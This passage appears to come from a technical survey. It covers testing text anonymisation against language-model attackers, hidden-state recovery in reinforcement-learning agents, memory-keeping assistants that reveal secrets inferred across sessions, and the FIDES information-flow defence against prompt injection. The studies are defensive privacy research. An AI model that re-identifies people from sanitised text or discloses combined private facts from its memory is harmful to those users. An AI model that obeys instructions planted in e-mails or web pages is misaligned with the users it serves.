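In the judgments, one masking program covered 99.7 per cent of names and other direct identifiers but protected only 33.0 per cent of the facts. Counting masked words is therefore a poor way to measure what a reader can infer. The share of facts protected does not show how many people an attacker could identify, because it gives a person's sex the same weight as a passport number.

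Adversarial anonymisation concentrates on one person. In the judgments, a version using Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected 47.2 per cent of the facts about the person who brought the case, but 36.2 per cent of the facts about everyone mentioned. Telling GPT-4.1 to redact a list of categories protected 67.4 per cent of all the facts, while adversarial anonymisation with the same model protected 35.9 per cent. On the short online posts, adversarial anonymisation did better, by 87.0 to 79.9 per cent, so a result for one kind of document may not apply to another.

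### Designing a sound test

A sound test needs an attacker at least as capable as the ones the text is likely to face. That means a current language model with web search and time to reason. The attacker should also know how the sanitising method works. For example, if a method replaces "Leeds", "York" and "Hull" with "a northern city", an attacker who knows this has only three places to consider. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) models an attacker with this knowledge, who uses Bayes' rule to pick the most probable original for each rewritten word.

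To measure re-identification, testers must know who the people really are. They should also run the attack on the untouched text and compare the results with blind guessing. If they don't know the identities, they can still test whether information survives. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) does this for differentially private rewriting by checking whether a rewritten text can be matched to its source among several candidates, using either a language model or text embeddings. A successful match shows that the rewriting left traces of the original, but not that a stranger could identify its author.

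Testers should report results for every person mentioned in the texts, and give the worst cases as well as the averages. The sample should include people whom no attack has identified before, so that the results can indicate the risk for a whole release. Deleting everything would pass any privacy test, so testers should also measure how useful the same texts remain after sanitising.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) did this for Google searches prepared for release under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The researchers set a limit of 0.47 per cent. They re-identified 0.094 per cent of the people they targeted and judged the risk of identification insignificant, although it exceeded the limit under some other assumptions about the threshold and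 uncertain matches. At the measured rate, a release covering a million people would expose about 940 of them.

Even a well-designed test goes out of date as models improve. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42 per cent of the interviewees in the 143 untreated AgentDoxx interviews when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95 per cent. A publisher can repeat a test whenever a better model appears, but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

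## Reinforcement-learning agents deprived of part of the state

Researchers who attack sanitised text often can't tell what the attacking model was trained on. Simulated tasks avoid this problem because researchers know the complete hidden state and can train an agent from scratch, so that everything it has learned about the task comes from that training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually learns to choose those that bring more reward.

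Researchers usually start with a task that an agent can do well when it sees the full state, then hide part of that state, such as velocities, positions or whole frames of a video game. They train one agent with memory and one without, and compare both with an agent that sees everything. If the agent with memory does almost as well as the one that sees everything, and the agent without memory does much worse, the agent with memory has probably used its history to reconstruct what was hidden.

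### Flickering games and masked bodies

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, trained agents on Atari video games. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not its speed or direction. They made the game harder by blanking each frame with probability one half. One agent received the last ten frames together. The other received one frame at a time but had a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from each step to the next. They trained the recurrent agent on ten-frame sequences, so both agents learned from the same length of history.

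An agent can finish a game of Pong anywhere from 21 points behind to 21 points ahead. On average, the recurrent agent finished 12.1 points ahead and the other agent 9.9 points behind. Two visible frames are usually enough to work out the ball's velocity, unless it bounced between them, and at least two of the last ten frames are visible 98.9 per cent of the time. The losing agent's input therefore nearly always contained the information needed to work out the velocity, but the agent had not learned to use it well.

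Pong was an exception. Across ten flickering games, Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic advantage for the recurrent agent, and in Beam Rider it scored 618 against 1,686 for the agent without recurrence. The effect of flickering also varied widely between games. In Frostbite, the recurrent agent scored 2,875 with every frame visible and 414 with half of them blanked. In Asteroids its score hardly changed, possibly only because it had never learned to make good use of the extra frames.

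In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) hid parts of the state in simulations of four moving bodies. In one version the agent observed positions and angles but no velocities, and in the other it observed only velocities. The table gives the recurrent agent's average total reward, which is comparable only within a row.

| Simulated body | Velocities hidden | Positions hidden |
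|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 2,693 | 1,980 |
| Hopper | 2,133 | 1,495 |
| Walker | 982 | 121 |
| Ant | 348 | 1,113 |

With velocities hidden, the cheetah and the hopper reached more than 80 per cent of the score of an agent that saw everything. An agent can estimate a velocity from two successive positions:

v ≈ (x₂ − x₁) / Δt

Recovering positions from velocities is harder than the reverse, because the agent has to know where it started and add up every movement since, so small errors accumulate. This probably explains part of the difference between the columns, but not the ant's low score with velocities hidden. When Ni and colleagues changed the learning algorithm but not the observations, that score rose about sixfold, to 2,124. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that hiding the velocities kept the agent from reconstructing them.

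With velocities hidden, the walker's score rose from 982 to 1,345 when the agent could also see its past rewards. Ni and colleagues suggest that the rewards helped the agent infer the speed of the walker's body, which the observations left out.

In other tasks the agent has to remember a single event. In Key-to-Door, it can pick up a key in the first phase and collect apples for reward in the second. In the third, it can open a door only if it took the key, which it cannot see after the first phase. The recurrent agent opened the door 99.6 per cent of the time. In Delayed-Catch, it learned to make 39.8 out of 40 catches on average, although it received no reward until the end of an episode of about 280 steps.

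The agent that sees the full state is supposed to show the best achievable score, but the recurrent agent beat it in several of the other tasks. Ni and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning, because they trained the full-information agents with settings chosen for the recurrent ones. A recurrent agent that scores close to a poorly tuned full-information agent therefore gives weaker evidence that it recovered the hidden state.

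### Looking for the hidden state inside the network

An agent may score well without working out the hidden state, because some ways of acting succeed whatever the state is. Researchers therefore also examine the network's memory. They often train a probe, a separate and usually simple model, to predict the hidden state from the network's internal values. They keep the network fixed while training the probe.

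When Guo and colleagues kept the objects in a simulated room in the same places throughout, their probe located the objects accurately, but they think it had memorised the places during its own training and read nothing about them from the network. In rooms where the objects moved between episodes, the probe found almost no information about where they were.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) compared a network's memory with the correct belief state, which they could calculate because they knew exactly how each task worked. One task was a T-shaped maze in which the agent sees a signal at the start that shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end. It then has to walk along a corridor and turn toward the treasure at the junction.

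To estimate the mutual information between memory and belief, Lambrechts and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish memory-belief pairs that occurred together from pairs matched at random. The better this network performs, the more information memory and belief share. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better network might detect more shared information.

With a corridor of length 50, the maze has 102 relevant states, 51 positions for each of the two possible treasure locations. If the agent visits them equally often, the belief has an entropy of log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best agents' memories held about 6.5 bits of this information, nearly everything an ideal reasoner would know. Agents with more of it generally earned more reward, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum.

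The total does not show which facts the memory holds. The agent's position accounts for log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits and the treasure's direction for only one. An agent that had forgotten the treasure's direction could still reach 5.67 bits, but it would turn the wrong way half the time. The best agents' perfect scores show that they kept the remaining bit.

### Facts that the reward makes useless

Lambrechts and colleagues then added quantities to the maze that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received noisy readings of them along with its other observations. During training, the mutual information between its memory and the belief about the maze rose, while the mutual information with the belief about the irrelevant quantities fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned to play perfectly.

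However, with four irrelevant quantities, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze, because they varied far more and so contained more information. Training for a task reduces what an agent retains about everything else, but a designer cannot rely on training to erase a particular fact.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained without reward, only to predict what a randomly moving agent would see. They built two versions of a small room containing two objects. In the first, the agent couldn't interact with the objects, and the probe could locate an object only while it was in view. In the second, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, which abruptly changed what it saw. In this version, the probe could still locate objects after the agent had turned away. When the agent had seen only one object, the network's values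 also showed places where the other could not be.

The objects were equally visible in both rooms, so an ideal reasoner given the agent's percepts could have remembered them about equally well in either. But remembering them improved the predictions in only one room. A trained agent tends to recover what its training makes useful, and its memory may lack a fact that its percepts reveal.

Giving an agent no reward for tracking a fact protects that fact much less than leaving it out of the agent's observations. A cleaning robot rewarded only for clean floors may retain little about who was in each room, but anyone who obtains its camera recordings can find out. If its developers later reward it for avoiding rooms where people are asleep, it will also have a reason to learn to track people.

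### Melted wax and hidden rice

Sometimes an agent's observations contain little information about a quantity it needs. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this with a robot arm and two kitchen tasks in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The robot used a latent world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. A second program used the numbers to classify the situation as safe or unsafe.

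In the first task, the robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A colour camera shows melting but not temperature. The safety system failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with colour images alone, but lifted it in all 20 when an infrared camera was added.

In the second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle contains rice. Kim and colleagues had the robot spill a full bottle 50 times and recorded the model's prediction just before each spill. Using colour images alone, the model put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent in more than half of the cases. It did so only once when it also had data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

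They also proposed a test that a designer could run in advance. Let X be an observation and Y a label that says whether the situation is safe. A probe looks at the compressed observation and gives each label a probability Q(Y | X). Then

I(Y;X) ≥ H(Y) − average of log 1/Q(Y | X)

The last term is the probe's average error. Dividing the result by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty about safety that the observation removes.

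| Observation | Uncertainty removed | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 22.1% | 87.0% |
| Wax, infrared camera | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Wax, both | 85.3% | 97.9% |
| Rice, colour camera | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 22.1% | 83.8% |
| Rice, both | 96.8% | 99.5% |

Accuracy greatly overstates how much the colour camera's images reveal about the wax. If only one moment in ten is unsafe, a probe that always outputs "safe" is right 90 per cent of the time without using the images.

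The test has two weaknesses as a way to tell whether a percept hides a fact. First, it can underestimate what the percept contains. Kim and colleagues labelled the wax as overheated whenever its average brightness in the infrared image passed a threshold, so the infrared camera should score 100 per cent, but it scored 80.1. The colour images may likewise contain more information than their score of 22.1 per cent suggests. Second, the test covers only the present. The colour camera scored 96.2 per cent for rice because it shows spills that have already happened, but it was poor at predicting them.

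A robot can sometimes act well without recovering the missing quantity. Kim and colleagues trained another wax model that received only colour images but also had to predict the infrared images. The resulting safety system lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its compressed images removed only about 15 per cent of the uncertainty. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but it could not judge the temperature well. It tended to lift the pan earlier than the system with the infrared camera did, and at much more variable temperatures.

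In the rice experiment, the researchers made the robot more cautious by lowering the predicted risk at which it would stop pouring, with thresholds chosen so that it would spill a full bottle about 12 per cent of the time. In the final trials, it did so 14 per cent of the time both with and without the touch sensor. But with an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, it went ahead in 60 per cent of trials with the sensor and only 18 per cent without it. Without the sensor, the added caution prevented most spills but also stopped most harmless pours, because the robot could not tell which bottles were empty.

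### From small tasks to general reasoners

Successes in these experiments apply to stronger reasoners more readily than failures do. If a small network can recover a cheetah's velocity from its positions, the positions contain enough information to determine the velocity, and a reasoner that knows some physics can recover it too. A failure may only reflect the training, as the ant's score did. In the T-shaped maze, one widely used type of recurrent network struggled with a corridor of length 50, while others learned to play perfectly from the same observations.

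The successful agents also had a good deal of help. The agents with masked bodies trained for 1.5 million steps in the same environment where the researchers tested them. Lambrechts and colleagues made their agents explore mainly towards the far end of the corridor, because random wandering would seldom have reached it. A general reasoner in an unfamiliar building may get no practice, though it can make up for this with side knowledge that these small agents lacked.

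General models also differ in which information their training makes useful. Language models learn by predicting the next token in large amounts of text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested what this training produces in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. One of their data sources repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. A predictor has to work out where each group of three begins. Many different beliefs about this lead to the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones.

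The transformer represented these beliefs separately. The distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). Shai and colleagues could recover the beliefs only by combining all the network's layers, so a probe of the last layer alone would have missed them. If large models do the same, they will represent any hidden fact that helps predict later text. Nearly all facts about people or places are relevant to predicting something that people write, so irrelevance to the training task is likely to keep far fewer facts hidden from a language model than from an agent trained only to walk.

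An agent's failure to act on a fact is poor evidence that it lacks the fact. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model gpt-oss-20b a small maze drawn in text, with a key, a locked door and a goal. The map showed everything, including the model's position. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked when the researchers asked, but still chose that direction.

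A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model has lost information. Okcu and colleagues trained probes to read the model's position from its internal values. On states not used in training, the probes identified the exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 13.1 per cent afterwards. Over the same interval, the model's actions became more consistent with its estimated beliefs and preferences. A designer who relied on the second figure might conclude that the model no longer had information about its position, even though the map in its input still showed it.

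## Long-running agents that remember what they observe

Many AI assistants now keep notes between conversations. After each session, software records what seems useful. Before a later task, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the language model's input. Without these notes, an assistant can reveal only what is in the current conversation, what it looks up or what its model learned in training. The notes also let it combine facts that its user mentioned months apart and for different reasons.

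*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an invented user. According to one session, "Wickerway Circuit" is a neighbourhood centre's repayment schedule for people behind with their rent. Another links the user's next payment to a sequence of steps after a renewal, a third links that sequence to Wickerway Circuit, and a fourth gives a date. Together, the four sessions show that the user is behind with their rent, though none of them states it. Weeks later, the user asks for a message to a letting desk about changing a payment date, and the message does not need to mention the overdue rent.

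What an assistant infers from its inputs is separate from what other people infer from its outputs, because an assistant may work out everything and still write a discreet message. If its inputs contain no information about the arrears, its message cannot reveal them either, but filtering the message does not stop the assistant from working them out. Yang and colleagues' MemJoin benchmark measures what an assistant states in its replies, and *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) measures what an outside application can infer from replies that may state nothing sensitive, so both studies concern outputs.

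### Secrets that no single session contains

MemJoin has 288 invented cases covering 12 kinds of personal information, such as medical, financial and immigration details. Each case spreads a secret over four or five sessions, three or four weeks apart. The secret links a person to a sensitive service or attribute, a place and a date.

To check that each secret depended on combining sessions, Yang and colleagues gave the transcripts to three language models. They kept a case only if no model could link the person to the service from any single session and at least two could recover the whole secret from the full history. They also required that no model could recover it after they broke a link between sessions.

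They then tested six memory systems, each of which processed the sessions in order and retrieved up to five notes for the final task. In the main test, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the replies and was told not to volunteer private facts the task did not need. It answered each task three times. A case counted as disclosed if at least two replies linked the right person to the service, place and date.

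The assistants disclosed the secret in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9 per cent when the model received the complete conversations instead of notes, and zero when it received no history. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of up to 31 billion parameters, and every combination of model and memory system disclosed some secrets.

These rates are weak evidence of how much the models could infer. At least two of the three checking models had recovered every secret when asked. Nobody asked Qwen3.5-9B to do so, so when it did not disclose a secret, it may have failed to infer the secret or inferred it and left it out.

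The memory systems disclosed less than the full conversations did, partly because some of them lost information. LangMem's notes contained the service, place and date in only 60.2 per cent of trials. But A-Mem and MemGPT always passed on all three, and their disclosure rates were still only 13.9 and 11.1 per cent.

Links between notes also affect disclosure. Where several notes shared a name or code, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a different label in each clause, then looked at 207 cases in which the service, place and date were still visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4 to 7.7 per cent with A-Mem and from 15.0 to 1.9 per cent with MemGPT. A designer who checks only which sensitive values the notes contain would see no difference between the two versions. Memory can also make a secret easier to state. Of the 40 cases disclosed with A-Mem, the model did not disclose 15 when it read the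 original conversations.

The researchers tested five defences on these two systems:

| Defence | A-Mem: cases disclosed | A-Mem: tasks completed | MemGPT: cases disclosed | MemGPT: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Masking personal values | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Removing shared names and codes | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
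| Passing on only one note | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Filtering the reply | 0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

Task completion is a weak measure of usefulness here, because the model completed 12.8 per cent of tasks with no history. The completion rate was higher with filtering only because some tasks required the reply to leave out unrelated personal information. The filter also received a description of what each task permitted the assistant to share, which a real system would have to work out. Removing shared names and codes hardly changed completion, but it roughly doubled refusals with both systems.

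All five defences act after the assistant has stored its notes. They can keep a secret out of a reply, but the pieces remain in memory, where a later task or a different model could combine them.

### Advice that gives away a diagnosis

Kim and colleagues describe a meal-planning app that asks a user's assistant for dinner ideas. The app cannot read the assistant's memory. The assistant never mentions diabetes, so a filter that looks for sensitive words would find nothing to remove. But if the assistant keeps taking blood sugar into account in its suggestions, the app's operator can guess the diagnosis.

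DP-MemView, their solution, is an interface between the memory and the model that writes the replies. The model never sees the notes. It receives a "view", which is a general instruction, such as to give advice suitable for somebody watching their blood sugar. The views come from fixed public lists. For each query, the interface works as follows:

1. It uses the query and the earlier conversation to decide which positions in memory to read. This decision must not depend on what the notes there contain.
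2. It looks up which protected attributes those notes could reveal, using lists that the designer has prepared. A note about cheap, low-sugar meals might be on the lists for both diabetes and debt.
3. It checks the remaining privacy budget for each of those attributes. If the next choice would take any of them over its cap, the interface uses a generic view and charges nothing.
4. Otherwise it scores each view on how well it suits the query and the notes, then picks one at random, favouring higher scores. It charges the ε of this choice to every attribute that the notes could reveal.
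5. The model writes a reply from the query, the view and the earlier conversation.

The only randomness that protects the notes is in step 4. The interface uses the exponential mechanism, a standard method in differential privacy, and picks a view v with probability proportional to

exp(ε u(v) / 2Δ)

Here u(v) is the score of view v, and Δ is the largest change in any score that altering the notes about one attribute can cause. In the main tests Δ was 0.6 and ε was 2/3. If two views suit the query equally well, notes that favour one as strongly as possible raise its probability only from 50 to about 58 per cent.

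The unit of privacy is the set of all notes that could reveal one attribute, which was four to six of the 28 notes in the tests. Protecting each note separately would be much weaker, since several notes may suggest the same diagnosis.

Suppose two memories differ only in their notes about diabetes. After the same questions and replies, the interface reads the same positions and has the same budget left with either memory. Only the probabilities of the views differ, by a factor of at most e^ε for each choice. By basic composition, the epsilons add up over the conversation, and step 3 keeps their total within the cap for diabetes, even if the app chooses each question based on earlier replies. If the memories differ in several attributes, the total loss is at most the sum of the caps for those attributes.

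### What the noise costs

Kim and colleagues built 320 pairs of invented memories. The two memories in each pair differed only in their notes about diabetes, pregnancy, debt or a recent job loss. They ran the same 16 queries with each memory and trained a classifier to tell the resulting transcripts apart. The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a transcript from a memory with the attribute above one from a memory without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A separate language model graded, from 0 to 1, how much the replies adapted to the attribute.

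| What the model receives | Classifier's score | Adapts when the notes support it | Adapts when they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic views only | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| The original notes | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| The original notes, with filtered replies | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| The highest-scoring view, without randomness | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| DP-MemView with a cap of 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

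DP-MemView is better compared with the highest-scoring view than with the original notes, because only the randomness differs. In that comparison, the noise reduced appropriate adaptation from 0.60 to 0.51 and more than doubled inappropriate adaptation, although overall reply quality hardly changed. Compared with the original notes, DP-MemView seems to protect people with almost no downside. Some inappropriate advice is unavoidable with this method because, as with randomised response, a suggestion that suits diabetics reveals little only if other people sometimes receive it too.

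The budget also runs out quickly. With a cap of 2 and ε = 2/3 per choice, the notes about an attribute can influence only three choices, though eight of the 16 queries were relevant to it. After that, the interface falls back on generic views.

A second version of DP-MemView spreads the budget over the expected number of choices. With eight choices, each has ε = 0.25, so notes about diabetes can make any view at most 28 per cent more likely. This version scored 0.56 for appropriate adaptation but 0.18 for inappropriate adaptation. Since the notes had little influence on each choice, much of the apparent personalisation probably came from specialised views that the interface would have picked without them.

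The researchers tested caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The classifier scored 0.54, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.61, so only the highest cap clearly helped it. But another observer might do better than this classifier, and as the cap rises, the guarantee weakens much faster than the classifier improves. With a cap of 2, somebody who starts with even odds on diabetes can end up at most 88 per cent certain, but with a cap of 8 the limit is over 99.9 per cent.

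### Outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only notes on the designer's lists, so if a note about buying glucose test strips is missing from the list for diabetes, what it reveals is not covered. The interface must also count a note toward the total ε of every attribute whose list includes it. When Kim and colleagues made the interface count each note toward only one attribute, it recorded a total ε of 2 for an attribute whose true total was 4.

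The proof also does not cover an assistant that chooses notes by searching their contents, as memory systems commonly do. The proof compares memories with the same layout, so an assistant that keeps adding and merging notes needs a separate analysis. Anything else that depends on the notes can bypass the protection. For example, when the interface released its highest internal score in one test, a classifier using these scores reached 0.976.

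An assistant can reveal private facts through its actions as well as its words. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who cannot attend evening appointments. If the assistant chooses times directly from its notes, the booking service can learn about the restriction. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, an assistant that never requests an evening for this user could not request one even if the restriction were absent. Hiding the restriction completely would therefore prevent other users from getting evening appointments.

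Finally, DP-MemView protects people from the app and not from the assistant's own software, which reads the notes in full.

### Adding up losses across a whole session

An agent may search a database, retrieve documents, write notes and send messages to other agents in a single session. In their survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (June 2026), Lahjouji and Colaco found no way to combine the protections at these steps into one guarantee, which they call the most important technical gap. They also list tracking a privacy budget over a whole session as an open problem.

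DP-MemView, published two months later, solves a narrower version of the problem. It adds up privacy losses at one interface, where every release that depends on the notes uses the same mechanism. It cannot include the loss from a redacted document or an access rule, because these have no finite ε.

Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that only information-flow control addresses both inference over a session and leaks from combining several steps. This method labels data and keeps the labels when software combines the data, so that a rule can block the result from reaching the wrong recipient. But somebody has to decide which data to label, and in MemJoin each note looks harmless when the assistant writes it.

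A fact can also spread beyond the notes. Lin and colleagues examine agents that use experience to revise their own prompts, train a model of the user's preferences or write reusable skills, which are stored procedures for later tasks. For an observer who sees both a revised prompt and the replies based on memory, they add up the losses as

Kε₀ + ε_v + B

where K is the number of private steps used to draft prompts, ε₀ is the loss from each, ε_v is the loss from selecting a prompt, and B is the cap on memory. If the agent writes a skill directly from its booking history, this total does not cover the skill, however carefully the other parts limit their losses.

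Copies also make deletion harder. Lin and colleagues report results from AfterDeleteBench, a test with 200 pairs of invented profiles. Testers could still reconstruct a fact 73.5 per cent of the time after the system deleted its original record. Also deleting every note derived from the original reduced this to zero, but the system needed a complete record of which notes came from which.

In a small experiment with A-Mem, Lin and colleagues found that this kind of deletion removed everything the assistant had originally stored. The assistant could then recover none of 24 unrelated facts, compared with 22 when they instead rebuilt the memory without the unwanted fact. When half the record of derivations was missing, the software failed to find 37 to 79 per cent of the derived notes.

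### Limiting what the agent itself learns

Designers have few methods for limiting what the agent itself knows. Lin and colleagues review methods for agent memory, most of which control how an agent stores, uses, releases or deletes information it already has. A few try to control what enters memory. MemPrivacy replaces sensitive phrases with placeholders on the user's device before sending notes to a cloud service, but several placeholders together can still suggest an attribute. HealthJev selects which details of a conversation about health to store. A filter that checks each detail separately would probably let in every piece of a MemJoin secret.

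In the closest attempt they describe, Kaneko and colleagues simulated a support agent over several sessions and measured how well a reader could infer users' attributes from its accumulated record. Anonymising the summaries before storing them made inference harder, as did telling the agent not to state or assume an attribute unless the user raised it. The instruction also kept the conversations more coherent. It affects memory because what users reveal depends on what the agent says to them.

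These results are experimental, and a stronger model might infer more from the same notes. Agents that monitor buildings have a similar gap. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that sensor streams that look harmless separately can together reveal where somebody is. They know of no deployed agent that turns a resident's general privacy preference into restrictions on the particular streams that would violate it.

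The counters and budgets developed for continual observation could provide such a limit if the designer applied them before the agent received any data. The limit would also cover any notes the agent made from the noisy totals, so the designer would not have to predict which notes the agent might combine. Hiding a lasting fact would still require a lot of noise.

Lahjouji and Colaco mention a related method for documents, which uses differential privacy to generate an artificial collection that an agent can search freely. This method suits a fixed archive better than a changing situation, which would require new releases.

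## How much a planner must be told to act well

An assistant that knows less about its user can reveal less, but it may also be less helpful. If the right action depends on a fact, a planner needs information about that fact to always choose correctly, which limits how much a designer can withhold from it.

Suppose a planner controls a pump with four equally likely modes: normal, overheating, blocked and leaking. The right responses are to leave it running, cool it, reverse it or close its valve, and each response does damage in the other three modes. If the planner observes only "normal" or "faulty", it has to guess which of the three faults has occurred whenever the pump is faulty. To be right every time, it needs an observation with at least four distinguishable values, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

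*AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) proves a more general result about the harness, the software between a language model and its tools. When the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out, changes it or waits. A harness without memory can guarantee safety only if, for every combination of observation and proposal, some action is safe in all the modes that could have produced that combination. The same reasoning applies to a planner that chooses its own actions.

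To find out how many values the percept needs, Zhong and Zhu draw a point for each mode and a line between any two modes that have no safe action in common. They then colour the points, using as few colours as possible, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The percept needs at least as many values as there are colours, and they call this minimum the observational variety bound. The pump has four modes and a line joins every pair, so its percept needs at least four values.

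The number of colours can be lower than the number of percept values the planner needs. Suppose actions 1 and 2 are safe in one mode, 2 and 3 in another, and 1 and 3 in a third. Every pair of modes shares a safe action, so no lines join them and one colour is enough. But no action is safe in all three modes, so the planner needs a percept with two values.

### Errors, memory and waiting

A planner needs less information if it may sometimes be wrong. For q equally likely modes, no two of which share a safe action, Zhong and Zhu show that an error rate of at most r requires

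I(S;O) ≥ log₂ q − h(r) − r log₂(q − 1)

Here I(S;O) is the mutual information between mode and percept, and h(r) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability r. For the pump, this gives:

| Highest error rate allowed | Information needed, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1% | 1.90 |
| 10% | 1.37 |
| 25% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0 |

The last row shows blind guessing. The proof uses the fact that each action is right in only one mode, so anyone who sees the planner's action can name the mode with the same error rate as the planner. By the data-processing inequality, the percept must carry at least as much information about the mode as the action.

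If the harness has a memory, the bound applies to the history and the current percept together, so splitting the pump's 2 bits across two percepts does not reduce what the planner must learn. If the planner already has the fact in its notes, it may need nothing from the current percept, and withholding the fact from that percept does not protect it.

Waiting can be safe even when a planner has no information, but it may achieve nothing. In an experiment by Zhong and Zhu, language models proposed updates, and a harness had to send each one to whichever of two servers was in charge. With full information, the harness completed all 428 episodes in which the model's proposals were valid. When the researchers hid which server was in charge, the harness broke no rules but completed no episodes, because they had programmed it to wait instead of guessing.

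That result makes the hidden fact look more valuable than it is. Another version of the harness that could send updates only to server A still completed 410 of the 428 episodes. Server A must have been in charge whenever it was needed in those episodes, so a harness that always guessed A would have completed them too, though it would have broken the rules in the other 18. A planner needs little information about a fact that is nearly always the same, unless the planner has to be right in the exceptions.

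### Handling data without reading it

For many tasks, a planner does not need to know the facts it handles. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a planner that uses this fact and is designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that an agent will read. The design withholds such text from the planner, so it also shows how much a planner can do without it.

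FIDES uses information-flow control, with labels that show whether data is trusted and who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of the two. FIDES checks the labels before the planner uses a tool. For example, it blocks a bank transfer if the planner read untrusted text before requesting it.

When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it and gives the planner only a variable, a name for the hidden contents. The planner can put this name into a later request, and the software fills in the contents. If the text needs interpreting, the planner can send a question to a quarantined model, a separate language model that has no tools. Its answer goes into another variable. The planner can open a variable, but after reading untrusted text it can no longer take many actions. A designer can reduce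 this problem by restricting the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final reply would be correct whatever the data contained. Forwarding the three latest e-mails to a colleague is an example. If the e-mails must be summarised before they are sent, the quarantined model has to write the summary, but the planner can still pass it on unread. A task is data-dependent if the right actions vary with the data, as when a user asks for a calendar entry only if one of the e-mails proposes a meeting. The planner then needs one bit, indicating whether any of them does. The quarantined model can extract the date and the guests without showing them to the planner.

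AgentDojo, the benchmark they used, has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. By their classification, the planner could complete about a quarter by passing variables along and about half with help from the quarantined model. The remaining fifth were data-dependent.

### What hiding the data costs

The table gives the share of tasks completed with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, when nobody was attacking the agent.

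| Setting | Planner reads everything | Planner cannot open variables | FIDES without label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 24.5% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 2.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 28.8% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Chat | 87.6% | 17.2% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

The planner in the second column is the only one that never reads hidden text, and it has no quarantined model to help it. FIDES did much better, but these totals do not separate the tasks it completed with the quarantined model's help from those in which it opened a variable. Some failures with label checks were by design. Many banking tasks, for instance, require the planner to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file blocks most later actions.

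The results also depend on which fields Costa and colleagues hid. They withheld the ones that attackers in the benchmark could tamper with but left others visible, such as payment amounts and dates. A designer who wanted to keep a user's finances private would hide different fields and might get very different completion rates.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) improved on FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and making it justify opening a variable. With GPT-5, their planner completed 72.7 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 57.1 per cent for FIDES. It could still read hidden text when it planned no restricted action afterwards, so these figures do not measure how many tasks it could complete without that text.

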